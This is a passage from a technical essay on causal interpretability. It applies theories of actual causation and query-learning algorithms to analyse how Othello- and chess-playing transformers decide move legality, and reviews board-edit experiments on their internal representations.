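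Mackie adds that something caused a result on a particular occasion only if no rival group was complete at the time. All four discs fail this requirement because each disc's rival line is complete. The emptiness of E3 passes because it belongs to both groups. Mackie accepts this outcome. If two bullets from a firing squad go through a man's heart simultaneously, people hesitate to say that either one caused his death, and Mackie thinks we are free to adopt a rule under which both did.

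The NESS test from legal theory drops the extra requirement. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and all four discs meet that definition.

The opposing disc on C1, by contrast, meets even Mackie's stricter standard. The only complete group in that position was the longer line, and C1 is a necessary part of it, because the line would fail if C1 were empty. It doesn't matter that changing the disc's colour would have completed the shorter line. In Mackie's parallel case, Smith and Jones caused the crime they committed, even though their boss would have sent other people if they hadn't done it.

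### Changing or holding the surroundings

The other main approach, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, still tests a suspected cause by removing it, but lets the experimenter change other variables first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes three versions. In the original, the experimenter may set other variables to values they didn't actually have, then check whether the result depends on the suspected cause. To prevent abuse, the result must still occur after those changes as long as the suspected cause is in place.

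The test for D3 starts by changing E4 to white, which breaks the downward line but leaves E3 legal along the row. Changing D3 as well makes E3 illegal, so D3 is a cause. The same argument works for the other three discs. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Günther, 2022) describes the same solution for a neuron e that fires if either c or a does. Whether e fires depends on c only in the hypothetical case where a is silent. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proves that a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl considered.

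Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets the experimenter hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Since E4 and E5 keep the downward line complete, D3 alone is no longer a cause of the move's legality. D3 and E4 together are a cause, because changing both makes E3 illegal but changing only one doesn't. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause.

Under this version, the only causes are the emptiness of E3 and the four pairs in the table whose joint change makes the move illegal. Each pair is a minimal breaking set, meaning that changing all of its elements reverses the prediction but changing only some of them does not. Mackie groups the discs that together support the move, whereas Halpern groups the discs that an experimenter has to change together to make it illegal. Finding either kind of group at E3 requires changing more than one disc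 at once.

In cases of preemption, holding variables fixed is enough to reveal a cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first, so Billy's never hits it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same step can show that C1 matters to the prediction for A1. Suppose that a network has one neuron for the longer line from A1 and another for the shorter line, and that the second neuron is inactive in the original position. If an experimenter changes C1 to the player's own colour while holding the second neuron inactive, A1 should lose its support.

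In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to GPT-2, an early language model. On one task, the model's backup components appeared more important than its primary ones, scoring 0.74 against 0.14. When the researchers included runs that held later components at their normal values, the primary components scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60.

Whether an element counts as a cause depends on which alternatives the experimenter allows. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane's poison is not part of a cause of Bob's death under Halpern's 2015 definition, because Bob would have survived if Julie alone had acted differently. If Julie's only alternative was to give half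 a lethal dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had acted differently, so Jane's poison is part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn finds it strange that Jane's responsibility should depend on Julie's options.

C1 raises the same difficulty. It passes the simplest test of a cause if its disc can disappear, but if the disc can only change colour, C1 passes only when the experimenter also holds the shorter line inactive. Halpern writes that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have found the one correct definition. The practical lesson for experiments on networks is to report the replacement values along with the result.

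### Whether redundant parts leave a trace

So far, every condition has been either true or false, but activations and scores vary by degrees. If two components both raise the score of a move, removing either one should lower it a little, and a sensitive enough measurement would detect both. Mueller grants that effects in a network will often add up like this.

If later layers add the contributions of two components, removing one has the same effect whatever the other is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is zero in that case. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how far the component's output moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. The interaction was negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers whose weights were compiled directly from written programs. Trained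 networks can have larger interactions. In GPT-2, inserting one attention head's normal activations into a run on an altered prompt raised the score for the right answer by 2.58, but replacing them in a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. The small drop was a poor guide to how much the head could affect the score.

In a second experiment, Yavuz measured how closely the effects of changing single neurons add up to the effect of changing several together. Yavuz asked a model "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, the main character, the model's answer changed to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and did the same for other questions of this type in three models. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects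 accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although joint effects were on average about a fifth smaller than the plain sum.

On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. No single neuron changed the answer, but the scores shifted gradually. This is good evidence for measuring scores instead of answers. It is weaker evidence that effects add up in general, because Yavuz chose neurons for their measured or estimated individual effects, which, as Yavuz notes, could miss neurons that matter only in combination.

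Additivity breaks down when a response saturates, or levels off as its input grows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x starts at −4 and each complete line adds 8. The activation is 0.018 with no lines, 0.982 with one and 0.99999 with two. Breaking one of two lines lowers it by 0.018, and breaking both lowers it by 0.982, so the two single effects add up to less than 4% of the joint effect. The single effects aren't zero, but researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and a threshold of 0.05 would discard both lines. As Mueller points out, using a threshold turns a graded measurement back into a yes-or-no one.

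Othello-GPT's training encourages saturation because a legal move has the same target probability however many lines support it. The network converts scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If each line added 5 to a square's score, a move with two lines would get about 148 times the probability of a move with one, and training would penalize the difference. A well-trained network must therefore limit the effect of additional lines before it computes the final scores, so breaking one of the two lines that support E3 should barely change its score.

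Changing D3 may have a stronger effect earlier in the network, where a neuron that responds only to the left line should still switch off even if the score for E3 doesn't change. But observing this requires finding the neuron first, and the neuron switching off doesn't show whether it affects the prediction. The output can also change just because the number of legal moves changes, as with the saliency of D4 for E3.

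Mueller suggests also running the experiment in reverse, by activating a component when it is normally inactive. This would work if each line consisted of a single condition, since restoring either one to a board that lacked both would make the move legal. But each line from E3 needs two discs. If all four discs have changed colour, restoring any one of them leaves E3 illegal, just as changing any one of them in the original position leaves it legal. A single change affects whether E3 is legal only on a board between these two extremes, such as one where the downward line is already broken and the left line is complete.

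## Board edits in chess models and under other training data

Most successful board edits so far have been made in networks that learned Othello from random games. Random games suit the method because they produce a wide variety of boards and the network only has to learn which moves are legal. Human games are less varied, and predicting them also takes some knowledge of strategy. Researchers have since made similar edits in chess networks trained on human games and in Othello networks trained on altered rules.

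### Removing a piece from a chess network's board

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this research because the moves determine the exact board position, and because a suitable notation lets researchers test a network's record of the board with simple prompts. Edits to that record came later. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. Each square has 13 possible states (empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour). Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with about 75% in an untrained one.

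Karvonen then picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the activations at several layers, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network relies on its internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions, and 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal on the edited board. Without the edit to the activations, only 40.5% were, mostly because the network still tried to move the missing piece.

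After the edit, the larger network treated the removed piece's square as empty, rather than merely avoiding moves with that piece. Its moves were illegal on the original board 14.6% of the time, but on the edited board only 8.0% of the time. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example a queen moving to the square that the pawn used to occupy.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran a similar test with 498,058 edits. Their 12-layer network was trained on human games and outputs a move as a start square followed by an end square. They removed the piece on the network's top-ranked square and summed the probability the network assigned to legal options on the edited board.

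| Network and source of the edit | Legal on the edited board, without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 8 layers, linear probe | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers, linear probe | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| Davis and colleagues, linear probe | 41% | 88.8% |
| Davis and colleagues, sparse autoencoder | 41% | about 41% |

Davis and colleagues also tested a random vector of the same length as the edit, a control that the Othello experiments lacked. The network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's vector, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size.

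The last row of the table gives results for edits made with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations using only a few active units at a time. These edits barely beat making no edit. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder, which learns without any information about chess, splits the activations into parts that don't correspond to pieces and squares.

Edits can also be combined to rearrange several squares at once, though the evidence here is a single example. After White moves a pawn to E4 and Black replies with a pawn to D5, the network gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing with the E4 pawn. Davis and colleagues used four vectors to move one black pawn from D5 back to D7 and another from E7 to E5, where it blocks the E4 pawn. The network then gave the E4 pawn almost no probability and the D2 pawn 76%.

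### Where the chess edits fail

About one chess move in ten is still illegal after an edit. The chess measures don't count legal moves that the network leaves out, so a network that put all its probability on one legal move would score 100%. Othello-GPT did better on a harder test, getting the whole list of legal moves right in at least 94% of cases.

Some edits fail because they also affect other pieces. When Karvonen deleted the C2 pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct. Success also depends on the strength of the edit. Karvonen got about 98% legal moves by trying a range of strengths for each position and keeping one that worked, so that figure is an upper limit. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* that the strength should fall exponentially as the list of moves gets longer, so no single strength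 suits a whole game.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. In Karvonen's smaller network, editing a single middle layer gave 85.5% legal moves, close to the result of editing several layers. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. Editing only the first gave 7.7%, well below no edit, so that edit disrupted the network without installing the new board.

### What makes a chess move illegal

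Chess combines its conditions differently from Othello. A move has to follow the movement rule for its piece, and afterwards no enemy piece may attack the player's king. For a move m by any piece other than the king:

illegal(m) = m breaks the piece's movement rule OR attack 1 OR attack 2 OR …

Each attack refers to the position after the move, since moving a piece can open a line to the king. An attack is itself a conjunction. A rook on E8 attacks a king on E1 only if all six squares between them are empty. In chess, then, illegality is the "or" of "ands". Legality is a conjunction of denials:

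legal(m) = m follows the piece's movement rule AND NOT attack 1 AND NOT attack 2 AND …

One complete line is enough to make an Othello move legal, and one complete attack is enough to make a chess move illegal.

Suppose White has a king on E1, a bishop on F1 and pawns on A2 and G2. Black has a king on G8, a rook on E8 and a knight that has just moved from E5 to F3. The knight now attacks the king, and so does the rook, because the knight no longer blocks the E-file. This is a double check, and White's only legal moves are king to D1 and king to F2.

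| Black's attackers | Pawn A2 to A3 | Bishop F1 to E2 | Pawn G2 takes F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook and knight | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Rook only | Illegal | Legal | Illegal, nothing to take |
| Knight only | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Neither | Legal | Legal | Illegal, nothing to take |

Moving the A2 pawn does nothing about either attack, so the move's illegality is overdetermined, and removing only one attacker leaves it illegal.

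Each of the other two moves stops one attack. Moving the bishop to E2 would block the rook, leaving only the knight's attack, so removing the knight makes the move legal. Taking the knight with the pawn would leave only the rook's attack, so removing the rook makes the capture legal. Removing the knight doesn't make the pawn's move legal, because a pawn can move diagonally only to capture.

Adding pieces works better than removing them here. If White's king is safe and the file is open, placing either a rook on E8 or a knight on F3 makes the pawn move to A3 illegal. One edit is enough to complete an attack, whereas an Othello line with two discs missing needs two.

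Both Karvonen and Davis et al. tested a simpler part of the rule by removing the piece that was about to move. That one edit always makes the piece's moves illegal, whatever else is on the board, just as filling E3 in Othello rules out a move there however many lines support it. Neither study reports separate results for positions in check, so their success rates don't show whether the networks treat several attacks on the king as an "or".

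### Othello networks with other rules

The rules of a game also affect how well edits work. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* compares networks of the same design trained on standard Othello and three simpler versions. One version lets players place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, another keeps the standard placement rule but has no flipping, and the third makes both changes. Probes could read the board in every case, but edits worked less well with each simplification.

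Without flipping, a disc keeps its original colour, so a network can find the colour from the list of moves and has less need to compute a board. Under the standard placement rule, every game without flipping fills the same checkerboard, so an edited colour contradicts all of the network's training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because edits also got much worse in the version with easier placement and flipping, where predicting the next move still requires tracking the full board.

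Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each game. One pair was standard Othello and the version that flips only the outermost two discs of a flanked line, so the boards first differ when a player flanks three or more discs in a line. The other pair was standard Othello and the version that uses a neighbour rule for legal moves and removes flanked discs.

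They trained separate probes for the two games in each pair and used each probe's vectors to edit the other game's boards. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with the game's own vectors. In the first pair, the two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers, where 1 means an identical direction. In the second pair, the similarity was only about 0.67, but the swapped vectors still worked. The games in the second pair have different legality rules, so the network must apply different rules to much the same internal board, which means that a feature shared between games is not evidence that they share a rule.

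This success contrasts with the poor edits in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, which also used a neighbour rule. Removing discs may explain the difference, since a network then has to track which discs have disappeared. Training alongside standard Othello may also lead the network to keep an editable board.

A network trained on two games also has to work out which one it is playing. Its rule therefore has an extra condition:

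(standard game AND legal on the standard board) OR (altered game AND legal on the altered board)

For the first pair, Chawla and colleagues traced this condition to the neurons of layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the neurons of layer 5. They then edited these components after sequences of moves that fit both games. Before the edit, moves legal only in standard Othello received 0.48 of the probability the model placed on moves legal in exactly one game. Pushing the components towards the standard game raised this share to 0.68, and pushing them towards the other game cut it to 0.01. The same kind of edit to another head in layer 5 had no effect.

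Ablating these components barely changed the usual performance measure, the total probability on legal moves, which fell from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Most moves have the same legality in both games, so an average over ordinary positions misses most of the components' effect.

In the second pair, by contrast, random games under the neighbour rule soon contain a move that standard Othello forbids. Chawla and colleagues calculate that only about 19 of 20 million such games would still be legal under both sets of rules at move 10. On longer sequences that are legal under both, the network mostly treats the game as standard Othello. The layer 5 probe for the standard board is about 99% accurate on these sequences, but the probe for the other board is only 67% accurate. Pushing the network towards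 the neighbour rule works at layers 2 and 3 but has essentially no effect at layer 5, so an experimenter who edited only layer 5 might conclude that the network could not be switched between the two games.

These results come from one training run per network and equal mixtures of two games, so it is uncertain how a network would organize many rule sets or one that is rare in its training data.

### The same board after different openings

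*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* reports that Li and colleagues' championship network scored 0.00 for openings that lead to the same board. This suggests that a rule based only on boards cannot describe the network.

That test is strict because a single move can make a pair fail. The network generates 30 continuations after one opening, using only moves with a probability above 1%, and the pair fails if any of those moves drops to 1% or less after the other opening. A network trained on expert play gives weak moves little probability, so a pair could fail because a legal move drops from 1.1% to 0.9%. The boards also came from random games, which don't resemble championship play.

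A second experiment avoids the 1% threshold. The networks played whole games in which each of their moves had a fixed chance of being swapped for a random legal one. With no swaps, all of the championship network's games were legal. With a 1% chance of a swap at each move, 66% were legal, and with a 10% chance, 5% were. The network trained on random games stayed at 97% or higher even when half its moves were swapped. In a game of 60 moves, a 1% chance produces at least one swap about 45% of the time, so the championship network played an illegal move in roughly three quarters of the games with any swap.

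Such failures have two possible explanations. The network may compute the wrong board from the moves and then apply a sound rule to it, in which case a rule stated over its internal board could still be correct. Li and colleagues' best probe for the championship network misread about six squares per board, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the internal board may be right and the predictions may depend on something besides the board, such as the opening. A rule over boards would then need added conditions about the moves that led to them.

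*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* offers evidence for the second explanation in chess networks. It describes move sequences designed to mislead a board probe. When such a sequence led a network to choose an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, especially in networks trained on large datasets. In those cases, the board information was available but the network's prediction was inconsistent with it.

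Board edits could help distinguish the two explanations in the championship network, but Karvonen notes that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried them. Karvonen suspects that the network was trained on too few games. Board edits worked on the chess networks, which were trained on about 120 times as many games, so a network trained on human games can have an editable board. But because chess and Othello also differ in other ways, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

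Davis and colleagues tested whether their chess network has similar activations when different moves lead to the same board. In the last layer, the cosine similarity for such positions was 0.70 above the average for the wider population, compared with 0.04 at the input. They conclude that the network's internal state doesn't depend on how the board was reached. The result doesn't fully support this, because sequences that reach the same board usually share most of their moves, unlike those that reach unrelated positions, and this could also make their activations similar. A better comparison would use sequences that share most of their moves but reach different boards.

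A network trained on human games can also predict moves better if it uses the history to estimate how strong the players are, as Karvonen's networks do. After 20 random opening moves, a probe classified 99.4% of games as low-skill. In such positions, adding a "high skill" vector to the activations raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The network's predictions for the same board should therefore differ depending on whether it was reached by random moves or expert play. A rule based only on the board could describe which moves are legal, but not which of them the network rates as most likely.

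Conversely, a network can treat different boards as the same. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* suggests that networks may group boards that have the same legal next moves. A rule that listed the state of every square would then distinguish boards that the network does not.

### Probing without edits

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on championship and synthetic games. They probed the models and compared their internal representations, but did not edit activations. Similar representations across models make it less likely that Othello-GPT's internal board is specific to one design. However, models that receive the same lists of moves may also share easily extracted information, such as which squares are occupied, even if their predictions don't use it. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network shows that a readable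 board need not control the predictions.

The same gap remains for probes that target the rule itself. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations that accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify which of the rule's three requirements, such as flanking a line, an illegal move broke. But the network might represent these violations only after processing the illegal move, without using the same distinctions to choose its next move. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to push the activations towards each kind of violation and see what happens.

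## Recovering a rule by changing sets of elements

Li and colleagues left open how to extract an "or" of "ands" from a network, even with unlimited interventions. Computer scientists had solved an abstract version of this problem in the 1980s, in the theory of learning from queries. That solution changes sets of elements and uses each result to choose the next set.

In the earlier example, White can play E3 along two lines after C4, C3 and D3. The board holds seven discs, on C3, C4, D3, D4, D5, E4 and E5. Each disc has a variable that is 1 if the disc stays and 0 if the experimenter erases it from the network's internal board. Whether the network still predicts E3 is an unknown Boolean function of these variables, meaning that its inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each intervention is a query that reveals the function's value for one combination of discs. Seven discs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations,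 few enough to try them all, but 40 discs have about a trillion.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

For E3, the minimal sufficient sets are the two lines, {C3, D3} and {E4, E5}. The minimal breaking sets are the four pairs with one square from each line: {C3, E4}, {C3, E5}, {D3, E4} and {D3, E5}. E3 must also be empty, but the experimenter does not change that square.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines such sets for any classifier. An abductive explanation, which answers "Why this prediction?", is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, which answers "Why not a different prediction?", is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all the others stay fixed.

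Each collection of sets determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal breaking sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets, and vice versa. A change that leaves one sufficient set untouched can't alter the prediction, because that set still guarantees it. For example, erasing C3 and D3 leaves {E4, E5} untouched. Once a change includes a member of every sufficient set, nothing guarantees the prediction, and some choice of new values will alter it.

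The two collections therefore give two ways to write the same rule. If the name of a square means that its disc is still in place, then:

E3 is legal = (C3 AND D3) OR (E4 AND E5)

E3 is legal = (C3 OR E4) AND (C3 OR E5) AND (D3 OR E4) AND (D3 OR E5)

The second formula states that every breaking set must keep at least one of its discs.

Changing a single element can break a prediction only if that element belongs to every sufficient set. When a move is legal along one line, every disc in the line belongs to every sufficient set, but when it is legal along two lines, no disc does. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that an element belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal breaking set. A complete list of either type of minimal set therefore includes every disc that matters to the prediction.

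Ignatiev and colleagues used breaking sets to examine a classifier that distinguishes real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, had rated pixels at the edges and in the middle of an image as important, without showing why. Many of the edge pixels were breaking sets on their own. The image generator sometimes leaves grey pixels at the edges, and the classifier relied on this flaw. In the middle of the image, two pixels often had to be changed together to alter the prediction.

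### A search that finds every sufficient set

The search alternates between two steps:

1. Start with a board on which the move is legal and erase one disc at a time. If the move stays legal, leave the disc out. Otherwise, put it back. Once every disc has had its turn, the remaining discs form a minimal sufficient set.
2. Restore the full board and erase one disc from each sufficient set found so far. If the move is still legal, another sufficient set must be intact, so return to step 1 with this board. If not, try a different combination. The search ends when every combination makes the move illegal.

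Step 1 comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), and step 2 comes from *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014). If the network follows the rule, the search goes as follows for E3.

| Queries | Discs the experimenter erases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | C3, C4, D3, D4, D5, E4 and E5 in turn | Only E4 and E5 have to go back, so {E4, E5} is a sufficient set |
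| 8 | E4, from the full board | E3 is still legal, so there is another sufficient set |
| 9–14 | C3, C4, D3, D4, D5 and E5 in turn, with E4 still missing | Only C3 and D3 have to go back, so {C3, D3} is a sufficient set |
| 15–18 | One disc from each sufficient set, in all four combinations | E3 is illegal every time, so the search ends |

The search recovers the rule with 18 queries instead of 128. The last four queries prove that there is no third line and also test the four minimal breaking sets. Erasing in a different order might find the left line first, but the final list would be the same.

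Mueller points out that testing every combination of a network's components is intractable, and suggests a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step, as a compromise. But a greedy search that starts with the component that has the largest individual effect would have no basis for choosing at E3, where each change on its own has zero effect. Step 1 avoids this problem by erasing discs until one has an effect.

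Abasi and colleagues also speed up step 1 by erasing discs in groups. If no sufficient set has more than r members, they divide the remaining discs into 2r groups and try erasing each group. At most r groups can contain a disc that has to stay, so each round removes about half of the discs. On a board with 55 discs and lines of two discs, this takes about 20 queries instead of 55.

Ignatiev and colleagues search for both types of set at once. Their algorithm proposes a minimal hitting set of the known breaking sets and checks whether it guarantees the prediction. If so, the proposed set is a new sufficient set. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the failure to find a new breaking set. They listed every explanation for every example in six datasets, which took between a few dozen and several hundred checks per example on average. However, each check used a solver to prove a result for all possible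 values of the other features. Their models were collections of small decision trees, which are easy to translate into logic, whereas Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters.

### Why the search should empty squares

A sufficient set of squares has to work for every setting of the other squares, but an intervention tests only one setting. In Othello, emptying the other squares solves this problem. Every board pattern consists of the empty target square and an unbroken line of discs, so emptying any other square can destroy a pattern for that target but never complete one. If E3 stays legal after every disc except those on E4 and E5 is removed, no arrangement of the other squares can make it illegal. Similarly, if changing the colours of some discs makes a move illegal, emptying those squares will too.

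A function is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Here, this means putting an erased disc back never makes a legal move illegal. According to *On Exact Learning of $d$-Monotone Functions* (2025), a monotone function is the "or" of its minimal positive cases. A complete list of minimal sufficient sets is therefore the whole rule for the position.

The search can fail if the experimenter changes the colours of discs instead of emptying squares. In the earlier example of the row from A1, B1 and C1 hold opposing discs and D1 holds the player's own. Changing C1 to the player's colour leaves A1 legal, so the search discards C1. Changing D1 to the opponent's colour also leaves A1 legal, because the line now ends at C1, so the search discards D1 too. The search has to restore only B1, so it reports {B1} as a sufficient set, although no pattern consists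 of a single disc. Emptying the squares gives the correct result, because the search then has to restore all three discs.

Erasing a disc was also more accurate than changing its colour in Nanda and colleagues' tests. But erasing a disc creates boards that no game can produce. For instance, the four centre squares, which include E4 and E5, are never empty in a real game.

### One line at a time

The search finds only the patterns that are complete in the chosen position. To recover the whole rule for a square, the experimenter also has to vary what the lines contain. The legality of a corner move depends on 21 other squares, seven on each of three lines. Each of these can be empty, mine or theirs, so there are 3²¹ (about 10.5 billion) possible settings.

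Testing one line at a time, with the others disabled, reduces this number enormously. Every pattern starts with an opposing disc next to the target square, so emptying that neighbour disables the line. For A1, emptying B1 and B2 disables the row and the diagonal, leaving only the column from A2 to A8. That column has 3⁷ = 2,187 settings, so testing all three lines separately takes 6,561 queries. In each line, 364 settings should make the corner legal, and reducing these to their minimal sufficient sets should give the line's six patterns.

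The saving is even larger for E3, which has eight lines with a total of 25 squares. Testing all the squares together would take about 847 billion queries, but testing each line separately takes only 486. However, the experimenter would have to keep up to seven of E3's neighbours empty, including the centre squares D4 and E4.

This shortcut assumes that the lines don't interact. The network might, for example, fail to predict a corner move when two lines are both complete, and testing each line separately would not reveal this. To check the assumption, the experimenter can combine the recovered patterns into one formula and compare it with the network's predictions on boards where several lines vary at once.

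### How many queries a rule can require

Angluin studies six types of query about an unknown rule, two of which matter here. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule gives "yes" for one particular case, which is what an intervention on a network tests. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed formula is correct in every case and receives a counterexample if it isn't.

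A learner that can use both types of query needs few of them to learn a monotone DNF. It starts with a formula that always gives "no". Each counterexample is then a case in which the true rule gives "yes" and the current formula gives "no". The learner erases elements from the counterexample one at a time, as in step 1 of the search, to produce a new "and" for the formula. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes this as "walking down the hypercube", because each erasure moves from one vertex of a many-dimensional cube to a neighbouring one. Angluin proves that learning a rule with m "ands" and n variables takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. A corner has 18 patterns, and each counterexample has at most 21 discs to erase, so learning its rule would take at most 19 equivalence queries and 378 membership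 queries.

But nobody can put an equivalence query to a neural network, and learning a rule from membership queries alone can take a very large number of them. The rule in Angluin's proof can be pictured as a move that is legal when any of n lines of two discs is complete. Suppose that the move is also legal when one particular disc from each line is present. A query with a complete line gets a "yes" whether or not this extra condition exists, so the learner can detect the condition only with a query that includes exactly the right disc from every line. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose one disc from each line, and in the worst case the learner has to try all but one of them, which means 255 queries for eight lines and more than a billion for 30. Equivalence queries alone don't solve the problem either, since *Randomly Fallible Teachers* notes that learning monotone DNF from them requires exponential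 time.

Abasi and colleagues calculate the cost of using only membership queries. For a rule with at most s "ands" of at most r variables each, out of n variables in total, their simplest algorithm takes on the order of

r^(s−1) + rs log n

queries. The second term is the cost of reducing boards to sufficient sets. The first is the cost of trying combinations to find out whether another set exists, and much of it is unavoidable. When r is much larger than s, any algorithm needs at least about (r/s)^(s−1) queries in the worst case. The same problem arises in chemistry, where researchers mix many chemicals in one test tube to find out which groups react.

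In Othello, different lines from a square share no discs, so the number of minimal breaking sets is the product of the number of discs in each complete line. Two lines of two discs have four minimal breaking sets, and three full-length lines from a corner have 7³ = 343. If all eight lines from E3 were complete and reached the edge of the board, there would be eight sufficient sets and 5,760 minimal breaking sets. A computer could easily test them all, but if a network had 20 separate groups of ten neurons, each sufficient for the same output, there would be 10²⁰ minimal breaking sets.

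Duality offers only limited help with larger problems. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. But modern solvers can often find one in practice, and finding breaking sets first is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set.

Angluin suggests replacing equivalence queries with random tests. A formula that is wrong in 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 of them. But random tests can miss errors in rare conditions, because these contribute little to the error rate. Suppose a formula for one line from a corner omits every pattern with four or more opposing discs. It lacks half of the line's patterns but is wrong for only 13 of the 2,187 settings, so it would pass 300 random tests about one time in six.

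### A precedent in recurrent networks

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used a better substitute for equivalence queries. It studied recurrent networks that had learned to accept some strings of symbols and reject others. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each. Weiss and colleagues wanted to describe each network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them.

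They used L*, an algorithm by Angluin that learns automata from membership and equivalence queries. To answer a membership query, they ran the network on a string. To approximate an equivalence query, they grouped the network's internal states into a few clusters, which gave them a second, cruder automaton to compare with the one from L*. They ran the network on any string the two automata classified differently. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the cruder automaton was wrong, they split one of the clusters and compared again.

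Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on languages defined by small random automata. For 36 of them, the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. Its advantage over random testing was clearest for networks that checked whether parentheses were balanced. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87% and 94% when the counterexamples came from random strings.

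The search also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no new counterexample for this network in 400 seconds. This suggests building Othello test boards deliberately, such as ones with a single long line, instead of relying on random ones.

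The method struggles with networks that haven't learned a simple rule. L* doesn't tolerate noise, so each irregularity in a network's behaviour adds states to the automaton. For the email network, it produced an automaton with 134 states that was barely better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time. Even when the two automata agree, they may not match the network. The queries were ordinary input strings, so the extracted automaton describes the network's behaviour but not necessarily how the network computes it. A search over Othello-GPT's internal board would also show how the predictions depend on something the network itself computes.

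### Editing many squares at once

No published study appears to have run a full search of this kind on Othello-GPT's internal board. Singh and colleagues obtained rules made of "ors" and "ands" for individual neurons by fitting decision trees, not by changing sets of squares. The search needs edits that still work when many squares change together, and the evidence on this is limited.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* reports that swapping the colours of a black disc and a white disc works about as well in standard Othello as changing a single disc. The swap works better than a single change in a simplified version of the game that has no flipping and lets players place a disc next to any of their own. In that version, changing one disc's colour always produces a board that no game could reach, because it alters the number of discs of each colour, and such edits mostly fail. A swap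 keeps those numbers the same, and when the new board is reachable, one of the editing methods works about as well as in standard Othello. A single edit may therefore fail because the new board is impossible, even if the network uses that square.

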